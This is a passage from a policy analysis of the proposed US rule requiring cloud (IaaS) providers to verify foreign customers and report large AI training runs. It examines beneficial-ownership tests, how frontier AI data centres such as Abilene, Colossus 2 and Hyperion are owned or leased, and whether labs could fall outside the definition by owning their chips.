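Any individual in the United States counts as a US person. A Canadian engineer living in San Francisco on a temporary visa is a US person, but would stop being one after moving back to Canada. The Center for Democracy & Technology expected providers to demand passports or green cards, because foreign visitors can get driver's licenses. But it described US persons as citizens and permanent residents, leaving out people who qualify because of where they are. A visitor already in Texas meets the definition, so the provider would need evidence of the visitor's location, and that evidence can go out of date. Providers would have to recheck customer information periodically and make customers report new beneficial owners, but an existing owner who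 moved abroad might go unnoticed for some time.

It is harder to say when a company is "located" in the United States. The Canadian company with a hall in Virginia has 50,000 chips there and probably some technicians. If those chips and staff make the company a US person, it is not a foreign customer, even if its lease is an IaaS product. US sanctions rules use very similar wording to cover the US branches of foreign companies, so a staffed office in Virginia might be enough. Equipment alone probably isn't, because a foreign company could then become a US person by shipping a few servers to Virginia.

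### Owners have to be people

The definition of a beneficial owner covers only individuals, so if a customer has a parent company, the provider would have to look for the people behind the parent. No more than four people can each own 25 percent of a company, and a company with many shareholders may have nobody who owns that much. For example, if a Canadian laboratory's largest individual shareholder has 12 percent, the laboratory's wholly owned Delaware subsidiary has no beneficial owner under the 25 percent test.

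The Bureau of Industry and Security did not define "substantial control" in the preamble to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), but asked for comments on what the phrase should mean. The wording resembles that of the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 law against anonymous companies. The Treasury's rules under that law count senior officers, and anyone who can appoint or remove them, as having substantial control.

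If the Commerce Department took the same approach, the chief executive of the Canadian parent would probably be a foreign beneficial owner of the subsidiary. On a narrower reading, only the subsidiary's president might count, and a president who lived in Virginia would be a US person. The wider reading seems better, since a foreign company could otherwise avoid the checks by hiring a local manager. It would still miss some companies, because the power to replace managers may belong to a board as a whole rather than to any individual.

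### Foreign subsidiaries of American providers

The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded these subsidiaries after several commenters asked it to, so the rule would not require an Irish subsidiary that owned and ran its own servers in Dublin to do any checks on the customers it rented them to.

The exclusion has less effect if the American parent owns the Dublin servers, because ownership by a US person would make them a US IaaS product. If the subsidiary held an account with its parent to sell that capacity, it would meet the definition of a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to ensure that the subsidiary checked its customers' identities. An American reseller could adopt the identification program of the company it buys from.

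### The exemption for American accounts

Under section 7.302(d), "this subpart will not apply" to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. The subpart contains the whole proposed rule, so these accounts are exempt from the training report as well as the identity checks.

A provider would still have to find out which customers were US persons. It would collect identifying information from every applicant and use reasonable diligence to check any claim to be a US person. A provider with no foreign customers would apparently still need a written program and an annual certification.

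For a foreign customer, the provider would record:

- the customer's name, address, email address and telephone number;
- the places from which it will use the product;
- how it pays;
- the internet addresses from which it uses or manages the account;
- for a company, where it was formed and who its beneficial owners are.

The provider would collect the same kind of information about each foreign beneficial owner and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, compares this with the rules for banks, which must keep such records for five years and also collect an identification number. The Bureau left out national identification numbers because it considered them unnecessary and unduly burdensome.

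Most of this information would stay with the provider. In its annual certification, the provider would report to the Department how many customers it had, how many foreign customers it had failed to verify, and the names of its foreign resellers, but not the names of its other customers. Investigators would have to ask for those names, so the training report is the only part of the proposal that would routinely identify a customer to the government.

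The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* objected that sophisticated attackers could easily evade the checks, and that state-backed hackers were the most likely to pass as US persons. This is convincing for a hacker who needs one server for a week. A laboratory that wants 20,000 chips would have a harder time evading them, because it has to negotiate and pay for a very large contract. But it may not need a false identity if it can form an American subsidiary.

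### What triggers a training report

If a provider knew that a transaction by or for a foreign person could lead to a large enough training run, it would have to report the transaction. A contract that was too small at first would become reportable if plans changed so that it could lead to such a run.

The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the interpretive rules meant to set the threshold had not appeared by April 2024, and the interim figure of 10^26 operations lapsed when the order was revoked. Only a description of dangerous capabilities remains, and it includes helping with social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) and spreading disinformation. The Center doubted that any large model would fall outside this description, and Mayer Brown thought it could include any model that generates text or video. A high threshold would probably have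 solved much of this problem, but a provider could not apply the current text with any confidence.

The "high probability" standard for knowledge comes from the export regulations, which have used it since 1996, according to the legal blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement. The US-China Business Council, much like SIIA, objected that providers cannot judge their customers' models, citing privacy and security.

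The Council's point is weaker for the largest contracts, because the test includes training that "could" result. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training. Together they would perform 10^26 operations in about 145 days. A provider that rented them out for six months would know, without seeing any of the customer's work, that a run of that size was possible. It would not know whether the customer planned to train a new model or run existing ones, so a cautious provider would have to ask.

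It would have to ask about much else too. Besides the customer's identity, contact details and ultimate beneficial owner, the report would include:

- the estimated number of operations in the run;
- the expected start and end dates;
- the customer's training practices, including the type of chip;
- how the customer protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- any security incident in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to the weights or the model's source code.

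The initial report would not have to include test results or describe what the model could do. The Bureau could ask for more information, and the provider would have to supply it within 15 days.

With a few exceptions, the Stored Communications Act requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before it obtains customer records from companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that routine training reports would make those companies violate the Act, and that the general emergency powers behind the proposal could not override it. It asked the Department to drop the reports or require them only from companies the Act does not cover.

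The second option would exempt the big public clouds and leave an odd group of companies to report. That group might include a company that rents a whole campus to one customer, or an investment vehicle that leases out chips, and some of these companies have the strongest arguments that they are not IaaS providers.

### An American laboratory in colocation

Suppose a Delaware company installs 50,000 of its own chips in a colocation facility in Texas. Its founders are American citizens who live in California and control the company. The facility's operator is probably not a provider under the proposed definition. If a court decided that it was, the operator would have to confirm that the company and its founders were US persons. The exemption would then end the operator's duties for that account.

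The laboratory would get the same exemption if it rented bare-metal servers from a company that is certainly a provider. The provider would not have to report anything, even if the laboratory used the servers to train the largest model in the world.

If a British investor living in London bought 30 percent of the laboratory, a covered provider would have to verify the investor's identity. The provider might not have to report the training, because the laboratory would still be a US person and would not obviously be acting for the investor. But the report has to name "the foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner", which suggests that the Department expected reports on some American customers with foreign owners.

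If the all-American laboratory agreed to train a model for a Japanese company, the transaction would be "for" a foreign person, but the laboratory's account would still meet the conditions of the exemption. The best way to reconcile the two is probably to treat the laboratory's supplier as exempt and require the laboratory to report. This fits the colocation example in the proposed rule, in which the American company doing the training has to report. It also shares that example's weakness, because a laboratory that only trains models for clients may not be an IaaS provider.

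### A foreign laboratory's American subsidiary

Suppose a Canadian laboratory forms a Delaware subsidiary, which leases the hall in Virginia and fills it with its own chips. The landlord is probably not a provider, and if it isn't, nobody would have to identify the subsidiary or report its training.

If the landlord were a provider, or if the subsidiary rented its chips from a cloud company, the provider's duties would depend on who beneficially owns the subsidiary, because the subsidiary itself is a US person. If the Canadian parent's chief executive has "substantial control", the provider would have to verify that person's identity. It would probably also have to report a large enough training run, at least if the subsidiary was training the model for its parent. If no foreign individual counts as a beneficial owner, the account would be exempt and the run would go unreported.

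American export controls deal with this problem by looking at where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Sending advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, generally requires a license, even if the company is in another country. The group includes China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November, the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the same test to companies that use large amounts of computing in overseas data centers. The test does not depend on whether any one person holds 25 percent.

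But the chip license requirement applies to destinations outside the United States, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered Entities Worldwide* (2026), and the November rule covers chips that go abroad. A Chinese laboratory's Delaware subsidiary could therefore fall into a gap between the export rules and the proposed customer rule. The export rules would take its Chinese parent into account but do not seem to cover chips that stay in Virginia, where the proposed customer rule would apply but might not reach the parent. Sanctions, the government's review of foreign investments or other controls could still stop the project.

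### A foreign laboratory renting through a foreign reseller

In this case, a Canadian laboratory rents 20,000 chips on bare-metal servers in Texas. It deals only with a German reseller, which has an account with the American company that owns the servers. The American company is clearly a provider, whether it owns the building, leases it or rents cages in it.

The German reseller is the provider's foreign customer, so the provider would have to verify the reseller and its foreign beneficial owners. The reseller would then have to verify the laboratory. The provider would not have to repeat that check, but it would have to certify the reseller's identification program every year and give the Department a copy within ten days of a request.

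If the reseller knew that the contract could lead to a large enough training run, it would have 15 days to tell the provider. The provider would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines can conflict, because a reseller that first learned of the training 40 days after the transaction would still have time to file when the provider's deadline had already passed.

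This is where the proposal would add most to export controls. The Bureau decided in 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to those controls, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese laboratory that could not buy advanced chips could therefore often rent them. The November 2026 rule restricts this in overseas data centers, but it does not seem to cover servers kept in Texas. If the Canadian laboratory in this example were Chinese, the proposed rule would at least require someone to identify it.

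### Who would be affected by the treatment of landlords

The table compares what would happen to four kinds of customer. "Report" means a report on a large enough training run, assuming the Department found the authority to require one. The last two columns cover customers that own their chips and house them in a colocation facility or leased building in the United States.

| Customer | Rents chips from an American provider | Owns its chips; landlord is not a provider | Owns its chips; landlord is a provider |
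|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratory with only American beneficial owners | Exempt | No checks | Exempt |
| American subsidiary of a foreign laboratory, with no foreign beneficial owner | Exempt | No checks | Exempt |
| American subsidiary of a foreign laboratory, with a foreign beneficial owner | Owner verified; probably a report | No checks | Owner verified; probably a report |
| Foreign laboratory contracting in its own name | Laboratory verified; report | No checks | Laboratory verified; report |

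The landlord's status changes the result only in the bottom two rows, and only for customers that own their chips. A foreign laboratory in that position would avoid checks by buying chips and leasing a hall instead of renting the same chips. An American laboratory would gain nothing from doing so, at least under this rule.

If leases and cages counted as IaaS, the rule would apply even to landlords with no foreign customers to verify. A landlord with ten American tenants would have to write an identification program, collect ownership information from all ten and certify the program every year.

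## How frontier training is housed and how easily it could fall outside the definition

A foreign laboratory that put its own chips in a leased building would probably avoid the checks it would face if it rented the same chips. How much this matters depends on how frontier companies get their chips now and how hard it would be for a laboratory that rents chips to switch to its own.

No public register lists who owns what, so the accounts below combine securities filings, company announcements and outside estimates. Many of the estimates are from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large AI sites through satellite images and permits. It measures the sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one NVIDIA H100, a chip that many leading laboratories used in 2023 and 2024. The laboratories at these sites are American, so the exemption for US accounts would probably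 spare them any training reports. Their contracts still matter because a foreign laboratory could sign similar ones.

### Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is the easiest site to classify. Crusoe (2025), the developer, announced a $15 billion joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, to fund the campus. According to a press report that the technology writer Siegler quotes, Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years, buy about 400,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips and lease the computing power to OpenAI. The same report names Crusoe and Blue Owl as the site's owners, while Ithildin's *Crusoe Energy Systems* reports that another company, Lancium, owns the land. A ground lease would explain the difference, but the classification doesn't depend on who owns the land.

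Oracle is the IaaS provider. It owns the chips, and OpenAI trains its own models on them. The joint venture supplies buildings and is probably outside the definition. Crusoe itself would be a provider because it also sells cloud services, not because of this lease.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the eight buildings hold about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and that the last two began operating around the start of November 2026.

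Crusoe is putting up two more buildings next to the original Abilene campus. OpenAI declined them and Microsoft took them, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* lists Microsoft as the owner of the chips and their likely user, and projects about 1,481,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2027, more than on the original campus. Microsoft is a provider if it rents the chips to OpenAI, but if it trains its own models on them, nobody at the new site is renting out computers. Crusoe's lease could be the same in both cases, and nothing suggests that the proposed rule influenced the change of tenant.

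### Colossus

The largest AI site in the world is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. It belongs to SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and now calls that business SpaceXAI. SpaceX says in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for investors, that it owns its data centers and their power infrastructure.

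The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the May version of SpaceX's prospectus in which the company says that it is training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 and that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity across Colossus and Colossus 2. SpaceX is clearly a provider when it supplies Anthropic, but not when it trains Grok, because then it has no customer.

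SpaceX's contract with Google is just as clear. According to Robonomics' *SpaceX*, an analysis of the company's filing, Google gets about 110,000 NVIDIA chips along with ordinary processors and memory, and keeps its rights in any AI models. This arrangement is hard to distinguish from providing "processing" on which the customer runs its own software. Data Center Map, an industry directory, nevertheless lists Anthropic as a tenant that leases data center space at Colossus 2. A regulator who relied on the word "lease" would put Anthropic in the same category as CoreWeave, which rents data halls.

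SpaceX paid for only some of the chips itself. An xAI subsidiary sold chips to funds run by the investment firm Valor and leased them back, in three deals worth about $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026). One of the funds spent $5.4 billion on GB200 chips and other hardware and leased them out under a triple-net lease, according to tEDmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*. Under such a lease, the customer normally pays for upkeep.

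This is a real case of a developer selling its chips and leasing them back, and the fund is probably outside the definition because it supplies only money. Fortune reports that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, concluded for accounting purposes that the subsidiary had kept effective control of the chips and that the deals were in substance loans, so SpaceX had to record about $9 billion of debt. The Commerce Department would not have to follow PwC's conclusion, but the fund could cite it in its defense.

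### Anthropic's leased chips

Anthropic rents computing from several cloud companies, but it is also building up a large supply under a more complicated arrangement, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes. Project companies own the buildings at five sites and lease them to Fluidstack. The sites have a combined 1,428 megawatts for computers and include Lake Mariner in New York, Abernathy in Texas and Hut 8's site in Louisiana, all mentioned earlier. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for help installing and operating the equipment.

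Anthropic leases the chips separately, for five years, from AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. The company borrows from investors to buy racks of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, and has $34.5 billion of debt commitments for more than a gigawatt of equipment.

Quite possibly, none of these companies is an IaaS provider. The project companies are landlords. AI XPV Platform looks like a lessor that pays for chips and delivers them, which suggests that it falls outside the definition. Fluidstack looks like a host for chips its customer obtained elsewhere, and it probably falls outside too if Anthropic could replace it.

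The details could change this. AI XPV Platform would probably be a provider if it had promised to replace failed chips, and Fluidstack would be one if it owned some of the servers Anthropic runs its software on. Broadcom, which helps supply the racks, has guaranteed most of the debt and could take over the lease if Anthropic stopped paying. Broadcom would be a provider if it then rented the running machines to someone else.

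Anthropic has also begun to lease directly from landlords. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a twenty-year lease with TeraWulf for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, due for delivery in 2027 and 2028. But most of Anthropic's commitments are still for rented computing. It has agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years, according to InterCapital, and Amazon owns the chips that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, Indiana.

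### Meta, CoreWeave and a colocated cluster

Meta trains its own models on its own chips. It was raising $3 billion in equity and $26 billion in debt for Hyperion, its campus in Louisiana, according to Longport, a financial news service. In October 2025, Meta announced that funds managed by Blue Owl would own 80 percent of the joint venture behind the campus, and that Meta would own the rest and lease the finished buildings. The venture is funding the buildings and long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment, so it is a landlord, and no party provides infrastructure as a service. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to hold the equivalent of 5 million H100s when it is complete.

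CoreWeave also leases buildings, such as Applied Digital's halls, but it fills them with chips to rent out, so it is a provider and its landlord probably isn't. Microsoft may be doing the same in Atlanta, where it is a tenant in a data center that QTS built and possibly supplies OpenAI, according to DC Radar.

Clusters in someone else's data center can be much smaller. SpaceXAI had 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s at another QTS site in Atlanta in February 2025, according to data on Globaia. The arrangement appears to be colocation. At typical utilization, those chips would take about eight months to perform 10^26 operations, the lapsed reporting threshold.

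| Site | Building | Chips | Who runs the cluster | Who uses it | Provider, on the better reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Crusoe joint venture | Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI | Oracle |
| Abilene expansion | Crusoe is the developer | Microsoft | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | None, unless Microsoft rents out the chips |
| Colossus 2, for Grok | SpaceX | SpaceX, some leased from Valor funds | SpaceX | SpaceX | Probably none |
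| Colossus 2, rented capacity | SpaceX | SpaceX, some leased from Valor funds | SpaceX | Anthropic and others | SpaceX |
| Fluidstack's five sites | Project companies | AI XPV Platform | Fluidstack, at least in part | Anthropic | Unclear, leaning toward none |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Hyperion | Joint venture of Blue Owl funds and Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta | None |
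| Applied Digital's halls | Applied Digital subsidiary | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | CoreWeave's customers | CoreWeave |

The five largest sites by computing power in Epoch AI's data are Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, which together have about 4.85 million H100-equivalents. Abilene and New Carlisle, where one company clearly rents chips to another, account for 38 percent of that total. Robonomics estimates that SpaceX has rented out about 40 percent of the chips at Colossus 2, which would bring the rented share to about half. If Fairwater Atlanta serves OpenAI, the share would rise to about two-thirds.

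This is only a rough guide to training, because laboratories also use these sites to answer users' questions. But it suggests that the definition would still cover a good deal of frontier computing if the customers were foreign.

### The chips needed for a large run

Suppose a laboratory wants to perform 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is five times the lapsed threshold.

1. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster must perform about 5.8 × 10^19 useful operations per second.
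2. An H100 manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, or roughly 40 percent of its peak. The laboratory would therefore need about 145,000 of them.
3. Newer chips do more. Epoch AI credits the first building at Abilene with 50,000 GB200 chips and 127,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip. At the same efficiency, the laboratory would need about 57,000.

Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus uses 824 megawatts for its computers and cost $31.2 billion to build and equip. That works out to about 0.8 kilowatts and $31,000 per H100-equivalent.

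| Run | H100s | GB200s | Power for computers | Cost to build and equip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in 100 days | 29,000 | 11,000 | 23 MW | $0.9 billion |
| 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days | 145,000 | 57,000 | 117 MW | $4.4 billion |
| Largest run around late 2027, if trends hold | 2.5 million | 1 million | 2,000 MW | $77 billion |

The last row starts from Epoch AI's projection of 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The training run in the middle row, which would have been near the frontier in 2025, now needs a little more than one of Abilene's eight buildings. A laboratory willing to wait longer could also use half as many chips for 200 days.

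### Buying and housing the chips, or renting them

The $4.4 billion in the middle row includes the cost of a building. The project debt on Anthropic's five Fluidstack sites averages $10.6 million per megawatt, which suggests that a 117-megawatt building would cost about $1.2 billion. That leaves about $3.2 billion for the computers, though the price of Anthropic's TPU racks suggests they would cost about $4 billion. If the laboratory instead leased a hall at the average rate in Hut 8's Louisiana contract, it would pay about $220 million a year in rent, probably for 15 years. Electricity might add $100 million a year.

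Google's contract with SpaceX works out to about $8,400 per chip per month. At that price, renting 57,000 similar chips for 100 days would cost about $1.6 billion. That is well under half the cost of building and equipping a site, although few providers would want to rent out so many chips for so short a time.

If a laboratory rents continuously, however, nine months of rent at SpaceX's price would pay for the whole site. Anthropic seems to have got a lower price by committing for longer. It agreed to pay Nscale about $45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts in West Virginia, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*. At that rate, 117 megawatts would rent for $1.9 billion a year, which would pay for the site in a little over two years. Both comparisons leave out the owner's electricity, staff and interest, and the final value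 of the used chips. Still, a laboratory that keeps its chips busy for several years has a good reason to own them, whatever the Commerce Department does.

Renting is much faster than building if a provider has chips to spare. Anthropic signed with SpaceX in May 2026, and capacity began to arrive that month. Google signed in June and was due to pay the full fee from October. At Abilene, it took about 16 months to go from clearing the land to having the first building fully operational. Investors expect to release the money for Anthropic's TPU racks in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive.

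An owner can move faster by using an existing building. xAI says it got the first Colossus cluster running in a former appliance factory in 122 days. But a foreign laboratory that wanted a 117-megawatt hall at short notice would be competing with other AI companies for it.

Large clusters break down often, so they need staff to repair them. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, most of them because of hardware faults. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 57,000 chips would stop about once an hour. A laboratory that rents chips can leave most of the repairs to its provider, while one that owns them has to hire technicians or a host. Anthropic's arrangement with Fluidstack shows that companies will sell this work separately, so a lack of staff makes owning chips more expensive but is unlikely to prevent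 it.

Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI has identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program and argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

A foreign laboratory might struggle to get similar financing. Broadcom guarantees much of the chip debt and Google supports the Fluidstack leases because both companies profit when more TPUs come into use. The largest group of investors with Broadcom's protection accepted 5.75 percent interest, while investors without it wanted 8.5 percent. That difference, which partly reflects who gets repaid first, comes to $110 million a year on $4 billion of debt. A laboratory with little revenue and no supplier backing it might not be able to borrow on either set of terms.

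### Would anyone switch to avoid the rule?

One view is that the gap matters little, because hardly anyone could afford to use it and avoiding the rule would not be worth the expense. Under the rule, an honest foreign customer would have to identify itself and its owners to a company it was already paying hundreds of millions of dollars. The training report would be more intrusive, since it would cover the customer's training practices and any security incidents. But it seems unlikely that a laboratory would spend $3 billion or more, and wait a year, to avoid these disclosures.

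If a laboratory bought its own chips and ran them at a large site, the government would have little trouble learning that the site existed, although it might not learn what the laboratory was training there. Lenders investigate the borrower, landlords investigate the tenant, and a large site is visible in satellite images. Cape Fear Advisors found several of Anthropic's deals in the filings of its suppliers.

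A customer who did want to avoid the rule would have cheaper options. Some commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2021 that special measures might drive foreign customers to providers with headquarters abroad. Like the US-China Business Council, ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) predicted that the customers the checks are most meant to catch would evade them, for example with shell companies or accounts somebody else had already verified.

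The other view is that the few companies that can afford to own their chips are the ones the training reports were meant to find. The reports were for very large runs, and a company that can pay for such a run can often also borrow to buy hardware. Several have done so for ordinary business reasons, including Meta for its own models and SpaceX for Grok. Companies may want to own chips for control as well as price. Either side can end the SpaceX contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, and Musk has said that SpaceX might need the computing power back. On those terms, a provider that gave notice on the first day of a 100-day run could take the machines back before the run finished.

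On this view, the reporting duty can disappear when a laboratory chooses the arrangement that suits its business, even if nobody intends to avoid the rule. The Abilene expansion shows how easily that could happen, since the planned site's status under the definition may have changed when one tenant replaced another.

The first view is probably right about deliberate avoidance, at least for physical moves into owned hardware. The second view matters more for judging the definition, because an unfiled report leaves the same gap whether or not anyone meant to avoid filing it. But its supporters sometimes overstate how much frontier training already falls outside the definition. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest developers, still rent much of the computing power they use, and Oracle, Amazon and SpaceX would plainly count as their providers.

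The evidence is also weaker than it appears, because every laboratory named so far is American and the customers who matter here are foreign. A foreign laboratory might be smaller and more dependent on rented chips, which would favor the first view, or it might have government backing and no trouble raising money.

The number of companies that could own enough chips for a reportable run would also change over time. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and two colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading system had been doubling every year. If the Department raised its threshold to keep up with the frontier, fewer and fewer companies could afford the chips. If it left the threshold at 10^26 operations, a cluster that costs $0.9 billion today would get cheaper with each generation of chips, and many more companies could realistically choose to own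 one.

Neither view gives enough weight to changes in contracts and ownership. A laboratory that already rents 57,000 chips could stop being a cloud customer without moving them. A finance company could buy the chips and lease them to the laboratory, with the old provider staying on as a replaceable host. The machines would stay in the same hall with the same technicians, and the change would take only as long as the legal work. The laboratory would take on the risk that the chips lose value or fail early, and a court that looked at who controlled the machines might still find that the arrangement involved a provider. Even so, this would be far easier than building a site, and large investors have already accepted something close to it in Anthropic's deal.

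### Compute providers as intermediaries

Much of the case for customer checks came from research on how compute providers, the companies that rent out AI hardware, could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require these companies to identify customers whose use passed some threshold. They argued that one advantage over controls on chip sales is precision, since a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and suspend access at any time.

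In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Egan and colleagues proposed four roles for providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. They argued that a provider could distinguish large-scale training from other work, and estimate how much computing the training used, mostly from information it already had.

The proposal depends on one company being able to do all four. Oracle probably could at Abilene, where it has a contract with the customer and runs the machines. For Anthropic's leased TPUs, the roles would be split among several companies. AI XPV Platform knows who is leasing the chips but probably can't see how they are being used. Fluidstack may be able to see signs of a training run, depending on what it operates. The landlord can cut the power but may know very little about the work being done. Together they could do most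 of what a cloud provider does, but the proposed rule has no way to make them cooperate. At Hyperion, no outside company could do more than the landlord can.

Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimated that there were about 500 large data centers worldwide, defined as those with more than 10 megawatts. The 99 AI sites that Epoch AI now tracks average almost 160 megawatts each. At that size, a developer can often justify a whole building or campus for itself and has less need of a company that divides machines among many customers.

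### The wording against evasion

In AGORA's copy of the text, the definition of a "transaction" covers arrangements "designed or intended to evade or circumvent" the special measures in section 7.307. It doesn't mention the identity checks in section 7.302 or the training reports in section 7.308, so it does little to prevent evasion of those requirements.

Adding those two sections would have a limited effect, because the wording only expands what counts as a transaction. A chip purchase already counts as one, since it is a transfer of value. But a laboratory that buys its own chips has no provider, and the definition of a provider has no wording against evasion. The same problem arises with a special measure. If the Secretary barred a foreign company from American IaaS accounts and it bought chips instead, the purchase might well be an arrangement designed to evade section 7.307. But the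 measure would apply to accounts with providers, and the company would no longer have a provider.

IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute behind the rule, helps a little more because it prohibits causing a violation of a regulation as well as committing one. A customer that lied to its cloud provider about its owners could therefore be liable. But a customer that has no provider and has not lied has not caused a violation.

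The Bureau could have added a clause like the one in its export regulations, which forbids any action taken with intent to evade them. Such a clause might catch a sham sale, in which a cloud company transferred its chips to a customer on paper but kept running them as before. It would be much harder to apply to a real purchase, because the Bureau would have to prove that the laboratory bought the chips to avoid the rule. The laboratory could cite the price of renting as its reason for buying.

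## Definitions that reach data centers and clusters directly

If the reporting duty did not depend on renting chips, the Commerce Department would not need to prove why a laboratory bought its chips. Other rules and bills put the duty on the holder of a large cluster, the exporter of the chips, whoever gives a foreigner remote access, or the operator of the building.

Two hypothetical cases help to compare the definitions. In the colocation case, a Canadian laboratory keeps 11,000 of its own H100s in cages in Virginia, about as many as SpaceXAI had in Atlanta. In the campus case, the laboratory fills a leased Virginia campus with 50,000 of its own GB200s. Neither case involves an IaaS provider on the better reading of the 2024 definition.

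### Possession of a large cluster

In section 4.2(a) of Order 14110, President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. This duty was unrelated to IaaS and applied whether or not those reporting had customers.

The Department put this into a draft regulation in September 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The draft called for quarterly reports on two things, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024):

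- AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- clusters networked at 300 gigabits per second or faster and capable of at least 10^20 operations per second.

Companies would also have reported their plans for the next six months. The Department raised the networking speed threshold above the 100 gigabits per second in the order's interim test. It also appears to have dropped the single-building condition, so a company could not have avoided a report just by splitting a fast cluster between two neighboring buildings.

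The number of chips needed to reach the 10^20 threshold depends on the length of the numbers they work with, because a chip does more operations per second on shorter numbers. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers. The threshold is therefore about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and 50,500 at 8 bits.

The 11,000 H100s in the colocation case come to about a fifth of the threshold even on the higher count, so nobody would have to report that cluster. But a single run of about nine months on it would pass 10^26 operations, and the laboratory could have to report the model instead. The campus is over the threshold on either count.

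The laboratory possesses the chips in both cases. A landlord has a weaker connection to them because it controls the outer doors but can't use or remove the machines. Law firms described the regulated parties slightly differently. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession* refers to developers and owners, while Akin Gump refers to AI developers and "hardware providers". A pure landlord fits neither description, though an investment vehicle that leases out chips could fit both "owners" and "hardware providers".

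This approach handles contracts that divide up the work much better than the 2024 definition does. Anthropic's leased TPUs may involve no IaaS provider, but at least one of the companies in the deal would have to report the cluster if it were large enough. Two companies might report the same cluster, which would create some unnecessary paperwork but do little harm. Meta would have to report Hyperion even though no cloud provider is involved.

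The owner of a cluster would not necessarily have to name the customers who rent it, so the Department would still need something like the IaaS rule to find them. The reporting duty also fell on "covered U.S. persons", according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). A Delaware subsidiary would be one, but the Canadian laboratory might not be if it held the chips in its own name, even though it is the kind of company the customer checks were meant to find.

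The proposal also had a wider purpose than tracking foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to know whether advanced models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks, and carried a limited risk of misuse. American laboratories would therefore have had to report, although the IaaS rule would exempt them.

The Department never seems to have finished the regulation. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and no final version has been found since President Trump revoked Order 14110 two months later. The revocation removed one of the two legal bases that Steptoe identified but left the other, the Defense Production Act, under which the Department already surveys industries that matter to national defense. A new cluster rule might therefore need less action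 from the President than the IaaS training reports would.

### Exported chips

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on remote access, exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "a significant volume of computing power to or for" a company based, or with an ultimate parent based, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

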